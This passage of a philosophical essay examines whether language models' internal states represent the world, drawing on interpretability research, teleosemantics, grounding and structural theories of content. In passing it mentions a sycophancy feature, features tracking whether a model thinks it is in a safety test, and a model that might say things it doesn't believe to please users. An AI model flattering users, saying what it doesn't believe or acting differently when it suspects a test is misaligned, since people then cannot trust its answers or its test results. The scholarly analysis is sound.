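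Another limit is that the features come from a substitute for the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a "cross-layer transcoder" to approximate the model's feedforward networks using components that are easier to interpret. They then replace those networks with the transcoder and trace how its components influence each other on a given prompt. The resulting diagram describes the substitute, and is a hypothesis about the original model.

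The swap tests part of that hypothesis. The researchers made it in the original model, so the change from Austin to Sacramento is a fact about that model. But the number of features, their boundaries and the arrows between them come from the substitute. The original might combine several components where the transcoder has one "Texas" feature, and swapping that one feature could have the same effect. The diagram also leaves out whatever the transcoder failed to approximate. And since the transcoder replaces only the feedforward networks, its features don't explain why attention carried information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. We can fairly say that the original model represents something about Texas here, but exactly what it represents depends on what determines the content of a state that a system uses.

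### From concepts to propositions

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers need to find which whole propositions a system represents, such as *Dallas is in Texas*, and what attitudes it takes to them. Someone can believe a proposition, want it to be true, suppose it or give it a probability of 0.25. Most researchers using sparse autoencoders look for concepts instead. If a tool shows that *kill* and *humans* are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

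A list of active concepts also leaves out who did what to whom. *Anji loves Bryce* and *Bryce loves Anji* involve the same three concepts. If a text places five people in five different countries, there are 120 ways to match the people with the countries, and all of them give the same list of concepts.

Some researchers have used probes to find whole propositions. Chalmers describes how Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes to determine, from a model's activations, whether statements such as "the chest contains the key" were true in a small fictional world. This requires a separate probe for each proposition. Feng and colleagues instead use one probe to find people's names, another to find countries and a third, a "binding probe", to determine which belong together. They can then recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method relies on an earlier finding that activations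 for items that belong together share values in a particular subspace. It improves on a list of separate items by showing how they are paired, but the researchers must still decide in advance which kinds of things and which relation to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't require that decision, and Chalmers suggests combining them with binding probes, though he thinks much work remains.

Some features may not correspond to concepts. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is sycophantic, but people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or without having the concept at all. We can't tell from the feature's activity alone whether the model has the explicit goal of being sycophantic or the feature reflects a behavioural tendency that the model doesn't represent.

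### From propositions to beliefs

A model can represent even a complete proposition without believing it. Suppose a user asks Claude to imagine that Dallas is in California and then to name the capital of its state. The right answer would be "Sacramento", and the "California" features would presumably be active, but the model would not falsely believe that Dallas is in California. The same features might also be active if it doubted or denied the claim. Similarly, an active feature for safety tests doesn't show whether a model has concluded that it is in one or is only considering the possibility.

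For safety, the attitude can matter more than the content. Chalmers points out that a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start one. Probes are of limited help in identifying goals because they need labelled examples. A researcher can check whether the key is in the chest, but has no independent record of the model's goals.

Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would record a model's attitudes as it runs. During a game of chess, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgment with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. He therefore considers logging only the attitudes active at the time, or only the most significant ones.

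Whether an entry in such a log is a belief depends on how the system uses it. A system will tend to do what it believes will bring about what it wants. It should also be able to use a belief for other purposes. Chalmers discusses an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who found activations in the language model GPT-J that were important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then edited the model so that it said "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, much as someone with a false belief would. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. The edit seems to have changed something that the model uses more widely than a memorised phrase, but less widely than a person uses a normal belief.

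A stricter account might require the model to mark certain claims internally as true and to use the mark when generating text. Goldstein and Levinstein note that some researchers report finding that models internally distinguish truth from falsity. Levinstein and Herrmann have argued that those studies are flawed.

Some critics deny that a program without a mind can believe anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a broader notion of attitude that doesn't require a mind. Under this notion, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. The broader notion is convenient for research, but it makes "the model has a goal" a much weaker claim than most readers will expect, so anyone who uses the phrase this way should explain it.

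### Dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. They take five conditions from theories of representation: internal states should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, relate to each other in ways that mirror relations in the world, and have been shaped by a process of selection.

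Much of their case rests on Othello-GPT. When researchers edited its activations to flip the colour of a square, its predicted moves changed to suit the new board, even if no legal game could have produced that board. A model trained only on games that began with three of Othello's four possible opening moves did just as well on games that began with the fourth. This is strong evidence, because the researchers knew the correct position and could test separately whether the model carried information about the board and whether it used that information.

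The same article reports contrary evidence. Othello-GPT may choose its moves partly through thousands of narrow rules. Models that learn "A is B" can fail to infer "B is A", a failure similar to the one on the prompt about a tower in Rome. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that representation may be a matter of degree and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of their conditions.

Beliefs and desires require more than representation, because nearly every theory connects them to action. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever happens inside it. Representationalism requires internal states with suitable contents and causal roles. On either view, the system's behaviour has to be stable enough to count as pursuing something.

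In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein drew their evidence about action mostly from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had previously played the responder. The 2026 version of their article adds coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. This is much better evidence of goals, since an agent that keeps working towards the same result after several failures is hard to describe without mentioning what it is trying to do.

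They still see reasons for doubt. Users set the agents' goals, and each session starts without memories of earlier ones. Neither point seems decisive, because people adopt goals from their employers, and someone with severe amnesia can still want a cup of tea and believe that the kettle is on. Products that save notes between sessions also weaken the point about memory. They also cite Millière (2025) as arguing that current alignment training creates shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, which is a more serious doubt. An agent's behaviour depends on pre-training, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request, and these may never combine into one coherent set of goals.

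Another objection draws on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that someone has a belief only if they can revise it in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so it seems unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's activations do respond to evidence in the prompt, so it could have short-lived active beliefs even if its stored information never changes.

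Cappelen and Dever (2025), cited by Goldstein and Levinstein, argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Their argument doesn't rely on any disputed theory of belief, but a sceptic can reply that a system without beliefs only produces text that looks like an answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2026) distinguish between having features for concepts, tracking the facts that connect those concepts, and finding compact principles behind those facts, all of which a model might do without having any desires.

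Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. Small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute one lasting goal to the model. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second suggestion needs independent support, because a wish to please could explain almost any output. They recommend having models play the same games under many different prompts to see whether their strategies persist. A representationalist would also want to know whether the same internal states guide the play each time.

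## Causes and functions as what fixes content

We can show that a model uses a state without knowing whether the state is about the Golden Gate Bridge, the words "Golden Gate" or the city of San Francisco. On the simplest theory of content, the causal theory, a state means whatever reliably causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, but it is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

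### A fox taken for a dog

The theory cannot account for mistakes, as the example of the white wall under a red lamp showed. If a distant fox in poor light triggers someone's "dog" state, the theory implies that the state has the content *dog, or fox in poor light*, so the person has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its usual name, the disjunction problem, in 1984.

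The "dog" state can have unwanted causes other than foxes, such as a microelectrode or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" Another is the image of the dog on the retina, which comes between the dog and the state whenever a dog is seen. Causal theorists have tried counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions. This excludes the fox and the electrode, but not the retinal image or the question, since both occur under normal conditions.

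*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an internet forum, applies the problem to neural networks. An image generator given a noisy picture of a cow at night might activate its "horse" vector and clean the picture up into a horse. Researchers looking for a vector active only for pictures of horses would reject the real horse vector as polysemantic, even though the network had just mistaken a cow for a horse.

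Each of these unwanted causes has a counterpart for the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The bridge's name and pictures activate the feature, but other bridges, which correspond to the fox, also activate it weakly. A quiz question about San Francisco might activate it without naming the bridge. Researchers can also amplify it, which corresponds to stimulation by the electrode. Words come between the bridge and the feature, much as the retinal image comes between the dog and the viewer's state, except that no light from the bridge reaches the model.

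According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Either the feature is often wrong, or its content is broader than its label. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well a feature's label fitted the text that activated it. A low rating means the label doesn't fit the text, but we can't tell from it whether the feature is wrong or the label is too narrow.

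### What a state is for

Teleosemantics, the most popular response, makes content depend on what a state is for. Hearts make a thumping noise, but they exist today because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function and the noise is a by-product. A stopped heart still has that function, which is why we can say it is failing. If a state can have the function of carrying information about dogs, it can also fail to perform that function, and that failure is a misrepresentation.

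Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, a state indicates that a dog is present only if a dog is present and, given the background conditions, the state makes this certain. A state can therefore never indicate something false, but it can misrepresent, because things do not always perform their functions.

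Ruth Millikan looked instead at how a system uses a state. She distinguished the producer of a signal from its consumer, and *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in a book on biology and philosophy, illustrates the distinction with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because each response helps a monkey survive when that predator is present. This also explains why the first call means leopard rather than something in between, such as the leopard's image on the caller's retina. Running up a tree is useful because of the leopard, whatever that image was like.

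Millikan's version assigns a fairly clear content to the "known entities" feature, which switches off Claude's default refusal to answer. The feature's consumer is the part of the network that then produces an answer. Answering is appropriate only when the model has facts about the person. If training strengthened the feature because it led to answers in those cases, its content is *someone I have facts about*, and it misrepresents when it activates for a name the model merely recognises.

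The bridge feature is a harder case. Its weak response to other bridges is an error if that response played no part in why training kept the feature. But if the response helped the model predict text about other bridges, it is part of the feature's function, and the label is too narrow. To decide between these, researchers would have to know what the feature contributed during training, which they cannot learn from records of its present activity.

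A commenter on the forum dialogue rejects this appeal to history and proposes looking at predictions instead. If a viewer's "horse" state is active and the viewer confidently expects torchlight to reveal a horse, but it reveals a cow, the viewer was wrong. If the viewer expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the state may have meant only *horse or cow at night* all along. This is a good practical test, and researchers could run a version of it on a model. As a theory of content it is incomplete, because it explains what one state is about by appealing to expectations, whose own content also needs explaining.

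### A model without a history

*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* notes that the overwhelming majority of teleosemanticists base functions on history. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, another forum post, treats Swampman, a perfect duplicate of a human being that forms by chance in a swamp, as a potential counterexample to this view. He would walk and talk exactly like the original, but the view implies that his thoughts would have no content, because nothing in him has been selected for.

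*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes two language models with identical parameters. One was trained normally, while the other got its parameters at random and matches the first by an extraordinary coincidence. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the second model's states would represent nothing, because without a history there is no principled way to say which of its outputs count as successes.

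Shea's work on representation makes this easier to accept. Functions can come from learning as well as evolution, since feedback can also stabilise a response because of its results. Swampman would start to acquire functions as soon as he reached for a cup, missed and adjusted his aim. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the accidental model would start to acquire them after even brief fine-tuning.

The reply shortens the time without content but does not remove it. Before that first correction, the two models would give identical results under every probe and intervention. Anyone who finds it absurd that one represents Texas and the other doesn't has a reason to reject the theory. In practice the case won't arise, since the parameter values in every copy of a released model come from training. But the theory still implies that a researcher who has only the parameters lacks some of the facts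 that determine content.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition contains only more unknown words. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same problem for the vectors in a language model, and first distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding".

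| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptual or motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word, so that both mean the same by it |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because all the other kinds connect one representation to another, which then needs its own connection to the world. (They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their role in inference.) Adding a camera is therefore not enough. The model CLIP, for example, learns to match images with captions, but that training may not give it the function of representing anything beyond the match.

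Two conditions for referential grounding come from theories like Dretske's and Millikan's. A state must stand in a suitable causal-informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. What people write about bridges depends partly on what bridges are like, so text carries information about bridges, and so do the states that a model derives from text. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, and they can still think about it. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that models differ from animals in depending entirely on such indirect connections.

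Their main argument for the second condition appeals to preference fine-tuning. If the people giving feedback always prefer the more truthful of two answers, training strengthens internal states that carry information about the facts, because that information helps produce such answers. The model can still make things up afterwards, since a state can have a function that it often fails to perform. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes pre-training, which favours probable continuations, from fine-tuning on ratings, which can reject an answer because its meaning is inappropriate.

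Grindrod objects, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), that it would be odd if such a "relatively marginal procedure" made the difference between having content and lacking it, when pre-training is what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content, since many simple organisms have states with content. The reply works, but the argument applies only to subjects on which raters rewarded accuracy. It may not cover a model's states for some obscure village, which may never have affected a rating.

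Penguins' flippers descend from wings that evolution selected for flight, but no one thinks flippers now have the function of flying. Some theorists therefore hold that recent selection determines a trait's function. On this view, fine-tuning could replace the content that pre-training gave an internal state.

The argument from pre-training is more tentative. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model that infers the situation can predict many texts with fewer parameters than one that memorises sequences. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues found that it encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. In a game with fixed rules, these states help predict legal moves because they match the board, and training could have selected them for matching it. Coelho Mollo and Millière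 expect this to happen only in limited domains, because most text follows no such rules.

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, a state's content need not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that unusual training produces partly "alien" contents, so that the nearest English label for a feature would always be slightly wrong. They also think there is a stronger case that newer robot models represent the physical world than that a language model attached to a robot's body does, because the robot models' training selects states for helping actions succeed.

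### Words, beliefs and the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) accepts teleosemantics for the sake of argument but reaches the opposite conclusion. One can reconstruct its case in five steps.

1. A state represents the thing that training kept it for carrying information about.
2. Pre-training keeps a state only if it improves predictions of the next token in existing text.
3. Information about which words occur together is what improves those predictions, so pre-trained states represent co-occurrence statistics.
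4. Fine-tuning keeps a state if it leads to answers like the ones people wrote or preferred, and these depend on what people believe.
5. Fine-tuning therefore redirects the content of states towards human beliefs, and the model still doesn't represent the world.

The third step is the weakest. A state of Othello-GPT that matches the board improves token prediction by matching the board. Similarly, the heart contributes to survival by pumping blood, and biologists don't conclude that its function is survival rather than pumping. Coelho Mollo and Millière can grant that next-token prediction is the whole model's "proximate function", as they call it, and still assign other functions to its parts. The step is more plausible for ordinary text, where a state that seems to be about bridges may have helped only by recording which words occur near "bridge". *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language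 Models* (2025) holds that everything a model learns from text is of this kind, such as that "Paris" occurs with "France" and "capital".

The fourth step is stronger. Suppose most raters wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Fine-tuning will then reward "Sydney" and penalise "Canberra", so a state that follows the raters' beliefs does better than one that follows the facts. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that models have access to truths only through people, who can easily distort them. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that a model's history of selection gets its connection to the world from its raters, whereas evolution selected animals for feeding and fleeing.

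But raters usually believe something because it is true. They prefer "Canberra" because they learned the capital from people who knew it, so the facts about Australia help explain why "Canberra" won. If an intermediate link were always the real content, a monkey's alarm call would be about a pattern of light and not a leopard. Millikan avoided that result by asking what makes the consumer's response successful. However, a model's response can succeed by pleasing the rater, which is what training rewards, or by being correct, which is what the user needs. Teleosemanticists who count only the effects that training rewarded have to agree with the challenge in cases like Sydney.

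In some training, developers use no raters and instead reward a model when its program passes a test or its proof passes a checker. People still choose the tests, but their opinions of the answer don't affect the reward. So even if the challenge holds for bridges and capitals, it doesn't obviously hold for states that a model uses to keep track of what a program does.

The paper also argues that a system can understand things without representing the world, so its conclusion is less dismissive of language models than it may sound.

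### Does gradient descent select?

Both sides assume that training selects internal states in the sense that teleosemantics requires. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of descendants. Pre-training usually adjusts a single network, by gradient descent. Each step changes a parameter *w* to

*w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the loss, the measure of the model's error, and *η* is a small positive number. If the parameter affects the loss only through some internal value *h*, then

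∂*L*/∂*w* = (∂*L*/∂*h*)(∂*h*/∂*w*).

The term ∂*L*/∂*h* measures how a small change in the internal value would affect the error. Training therefore changes the parameters that produce a state according to how the state affects the model's predictions. Teleosemantics needs this kind of explanation, in which a state is there because of its effects.

No variants compete in gradient descent, but several teleosemanticists hold that functions can arise without competition for reproduction. Dretske allowed functions to come from conditioning, and Justin Garson argues that it is enough for some items in a system to persist while others don't, as happens with connections in the brain. Gradient descent fits Dretske's model better than Garson's, because it reshapes states gradually and seldom discards them. Developers also select between models in the more familiar way, by testing several versions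 and building on the ones that do well.

However, a state does not acquire a function just by surviving training. If its value has no effect on the loss, ∂*L*/∂*h* is zero and the parameters behind it stay unchanged, so the state is more like the sound a heart makes than the pumping of blood. Gradient descent can plausibly select states, but this alone does not settle what it selects them for. If the bridge and texts about the bridge always occur together in training, the gradient is the same whether we describe the state as being about one or the other.

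### Two bridges and two worlds

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, identifies which differences in the world can affect the loss at all. Let *W* be the state of the world, *C* a stretch of text and *Y* the next token. An encoding gives each world state a code *X*, and may give several states the same one. The lowest average loss for a predictor that receives the code and the text is

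*H*(*Y* | *C*, *W*) + *I*(*Y*; *W* | *C*, *X*).

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the state of the world. The second, the penalty for merging states, is the information about the next token that the encoding loses. This penalty is zero if and only if the encoding merges only states that give the same next-token probabilities in almost every training context. The set of training contexts is the "task ecology" of the title.

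Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with an orange Golden Gate Bridge and one with a grey one. After "The bridge is painted", the next word in the orange world is "orange" 90% of the time and "grey" 10% of the time, and in the grey world these percentages are reversed. A predictor that distinguishes the worlds can achieve an average loss of about 0.47 bits on this word. One that merges them can do no better than give each colour a 50% chance, for a loss of 1 bit. Merging therefore adds about 0.53 bits of loss, so the best possible model has to distinguish the worlds.

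If the phrase occurs in only one in a thousand contexts, and the worlds are otherwise alike, the average penalty falls to about 0.0005 bits per token. Dalla Riva shows that pressure towards simpler encodings first removes distinctions that bring so little gain. A model could then perform almost perfectly in training and still fail users who ask about the colour of bridges.

Now suppose that everyone in the grey world believes the bridge is orange and writes accordingly. The texts in the two worlds are identical, so merging the worlds doesn't increase a model's prediction error, and no amount of training on text prediction can force the model to tell them apart. This supports the selection-history challenge, but only when no text contains evidence that the belief is false. If the training data includes even a few invoices for grey paint from the grey world, merging the worlds does increase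 prediction error.

The theorem describes the best possible encoding, but Dalla Riva says it doesn't show that real training will find it. It also gives the encoder direct access to the state of the world, which a language model has to infer. The experiments are small and use translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*, with languages standing in for world states. In one exact calculation, the number of groups the encoding had to keep apart rose from one to two, three and then five as the contexts became more varied.

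Post-training can restore distinctions that text prediction supports only weakly, under explicit assumptions about how models vary and inherit properties from earlier ones. But examples in a prompt don't let a model with fixed parameters separate more world states than it could before. This result counts against a further suggestion by Coelho Mollo and Millière that a prompt with the right examples could give a model's states new world-involving functions as it runs.

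A model that distinguishes the world where the bridge is orange from the one where it is grey does not necessarily represent the bridge's colour, since its state could instead mean that people write "orange". The theorem limits which contents are possible, but we still need a theory of content to determine which of the remaining ones is correct.

### The charge of circularity

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics and several rival theories cannot explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything, because each at some point uses concepts that apply only to systems that already represent. In Dretske's theory, for example, an indicator gets its function during a period of learning, but Wu objects that the system must already have the right organisation to learn.

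Wu asks about states that stand for something, are used by the system according to what they are about, and can be wrong in a way that registers in the system's own organisation. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have made the related objection that simple minds can target things in the world without any states that have content. Mann (2021) disputes this.

Teleosemanticists can reply that learning requires a mechanism that changes in response to results, and such a mechanism need not represent anything. Before training, a language model has random parameters, a formula for its loss and a rule for updating. We can fully describe training in terms of correlations, numerical errors and changes that persist because they reduce those errors, without assuming that any state is already about bridges. Wu could answer that the result is only a statistical encoding until the system uses its states according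 to what they are about. But teleosemantics is a theory of what such use consists in, so someone who demands more is rejecting the theory without showing that it is circular. Requiring the system itself to recognise its errors is also strict. In some optical illusions, cells in the visual cortex respond to edges that aren't there, and on most teleosemantic accounts they misrepresent whether or not anything else in the brain detects the error.

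The charge is stronger against language models than against animals, because people with thoughts of their own wrote the training text and rated the answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this dependence but hold that a model's states can be about uranium without anyone interpreting them, just as a reader's thoughts can, even though both learned about it from other people. On this account, training can pass content on to a model, but the first content must have arisen in creatures that did not get it from others.

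## Structure and inference as what fixes content

Teleosemantics explains a state's content by its history, while two other kinds of theory explain it by relations. According to structural theories, internal states represent things when the relations among the states match the relations among the things. According to conceptual role theories, a state's content comes from its role in inference, meaning what leads to it and what it leads to.

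### Mirroring

Let *V* be a set of internal states with a relation *R* among them, and let *W* be a set of things in the world with a relation *S*. A structural correspondence is a function *m* that assigns a member of *W* to each member of *V* so that, for any two states *a* and *b*,

*R*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *S*(*m*(*a*), *m*(*b*)).

The two relations need not be of the same kind. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams gives the example of a rat's "place cells". Each cell fires mainly when the rat is in one spot, and cells for adjacent spots are strongly connected, so connection strength mirrors nearness. In a language model, *R* is usually distance or order in the space of activations. If the activations for the French Revolution, the Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall lie in that order along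 some direction, "further along" mirrors "later than". Measurements are noisy, so researchers usually report how closely two sets of distances or positions agree.

### Boards, places and colours

The Othello experiment comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). The model had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to, and it was given no information about which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Non-linear probes recovered the board from the trained network with 1.7% error, but their error never fell below 25% on an untrained network. Linear probes had at least 20% error even on the trained network.

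Li and colleagues edited the model's activations to change one square of the board they represented. Across 1,000 positions, the model's predictions for the new board averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. Across another 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

Most of this evidence is about single squares, so a causal theory can explain it equally well. A plot of the probes' weights, with one point per square and lines between neighbours, is more direct evidence about structure. The trained network's plot resembled the board's grid somewhat more clearly than the untrained network's, which was already a jumbled grid.

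Later work strengthened the main finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that linear probes do work on the same model if they look for "mine" and "yours". *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) puts the accuracy above 99%. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, learned very similar board features, and that the board could be recovered without supervision with up to 99% accuracy. Othello-GPT may still choose many of its moves through narrow rules.

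Williams describes two findings from ordinary language. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues gave BERT and two related models prompts with colour words such as "violet" and "olive". They compared the activations with CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system based on how people see colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the places and dates of landmarks and events from the activations of Llama 2. Activity along certain directions followed the order of the events in time, and places showed a similar pattern.

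Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reproduced the colour result and obtained roughly the same layout from which colours occur together in photographs. Chen and colleagues followed up the place result by moving the activations of two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, away from a city's true coordinates. This made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving the activations towards the true coordinates helped only slightly.

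### Correspondences are cheap

The main objection to structural theories is that a correspondence exists between almost any two structures of the same size. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a version of it against Bertrand Russell in 1928. For example, we can pair 64 grains of sand with the squares of an Othello board in any way we like, and call two grains "related" whenever their squares are adjacent. The grains then correspond perfectly to the board, but they plainly don't represent it.

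The findings about models are less arbitrary than this. Researchers choose the relation in advance, such as order along a direction, and pair each state with the event named in the prompt. Ten events can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and only two, forwards and backwards, match the calendar. But the direction is selected by training the probe, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, training can usually find a direction that puts ten points in any order. The result is therefore informative only if the direction also correctly orders events that the probe was not trained on.

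Even a correspondence that isn't a coincidence may be irrelevant to content, so most structural theorists require the system to exploit the correspondence. Following Shea, Williams divides this requirement into two parts.

First, later processing must be sensitive to the relation itself. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour and their shades happen to mirror some relation in the world. Nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they represent nothing. Language models do respond to some relations between activations. Merullo and colleagues extracted the vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to the activation for "China" produced "Beijing". Such interventions had no effect in 37% of cases.

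The correspondence must also help explain why the system succeeds. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might even use the distances between its own patterns. But the asteroids still wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

### What a text-only model can exploit

For language models, the statistics of word use are a more serious rival candidate for content than the asteroids. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that partly reflect how the colours look, so the statistics of colour words also mirror the colours. A model could exploit its match with the statistics, and its match with the colours would be a side effect.

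Williams argues that choosing between these requires knowing what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a question about the capital, but it would still be the most likely next word. Like teleosemanticists, Williams looks to training to decide which standard applies, so "Warsaw" would still be a success for a model that has only been pre-trained.

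A model pre-trained to predict text may represent more than words. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might first work out a country's real capital and then give a different one. It would then be using an accurate representation of the world to predict text.

Williams proposes an experiment to find out. In text, some countries appear more often with another city than with their capital, such as Australia with Sydney or Nigeria with Lagos. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves performance more. They would have to score a pre-trained model by how probable its words are, and a fine-tuned model by whether they are true. Chen and colleagues' experiment comes close, but it tested only the match with real locations and scored pre-trained models by whether their answers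 were true. Williams therefore concludes that text-trained models could represent the world in this way, but that whether they do is an open empirical question.

This conclusion is sensible, but it weakens the case for structure as an alternative to history. If training determines what counts as success, and success determines which correspondence matters, two identical networks with different histories could again differ in content. Still, unlike a history of selection alone, structure explains how a model could place a city it has rarely read about by its relations to better-known ones.

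### One picture of reality

A structural theorist might hope to avoid choosing between words and the world by comparing models. If a network trained on photographs and one trained on text arrive at the same structure, the obvious explanation is that both have learned the structure of what the photographs and text are about. Huh and colleagues propose that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things.

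They measure the similarity of two models by comparing their kernels. A kernel is a table of similarities between inputs. For images *x*ᵢ with captions *y*ᵢ, the two tables are

*K*_img(*i*, *j*) = *f*_img(*x*ᵢ)·*f*_img(*x*ⱼ) and *K*_text(*i*, *j*) = *f*_text(*y*ᵢ)·*f*_text(*y*ⱼ),

where *f* gives a model's activation for an input. For each of 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, the researchers find the ten most similar items in each table and calculate the fraction that appear in both lists. The alignment score is the average of these fractions.

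More capable language models aligned better with vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, which means the two kinds of model shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

They also give a theoretical argument. Imagine a world of discrete events in which each kind of sensor records every event in its own unique way. A network that learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs will, under mild conditions, end up with a kernel equal, apart from a constant, to

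log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))].

This is zero if *a* and *b* occur together as often as chance predicts, and log 3, or about 1.1, if they do so three times as often. Recording the events as pictures or as words doesn't change these probabilities, so both networks learn the same kernel.

Real pictures and words don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. Even in the ideal case, the shared kernel contains only how often pairs of events occur together, so it captures much less of reality than the reference to Plato suggests.

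### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare all the similarities between inputs at once. Even for unrelated representations, the expected CKA score grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of components in an activation and *n* is the number of inputs, so wider models score higher. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

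To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then recompute the best score over all layers. They repeat this many times and take the value *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the real score is *s* and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

max[(*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), 0].

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

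Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis because it concerns relations between things rather than one overall form.

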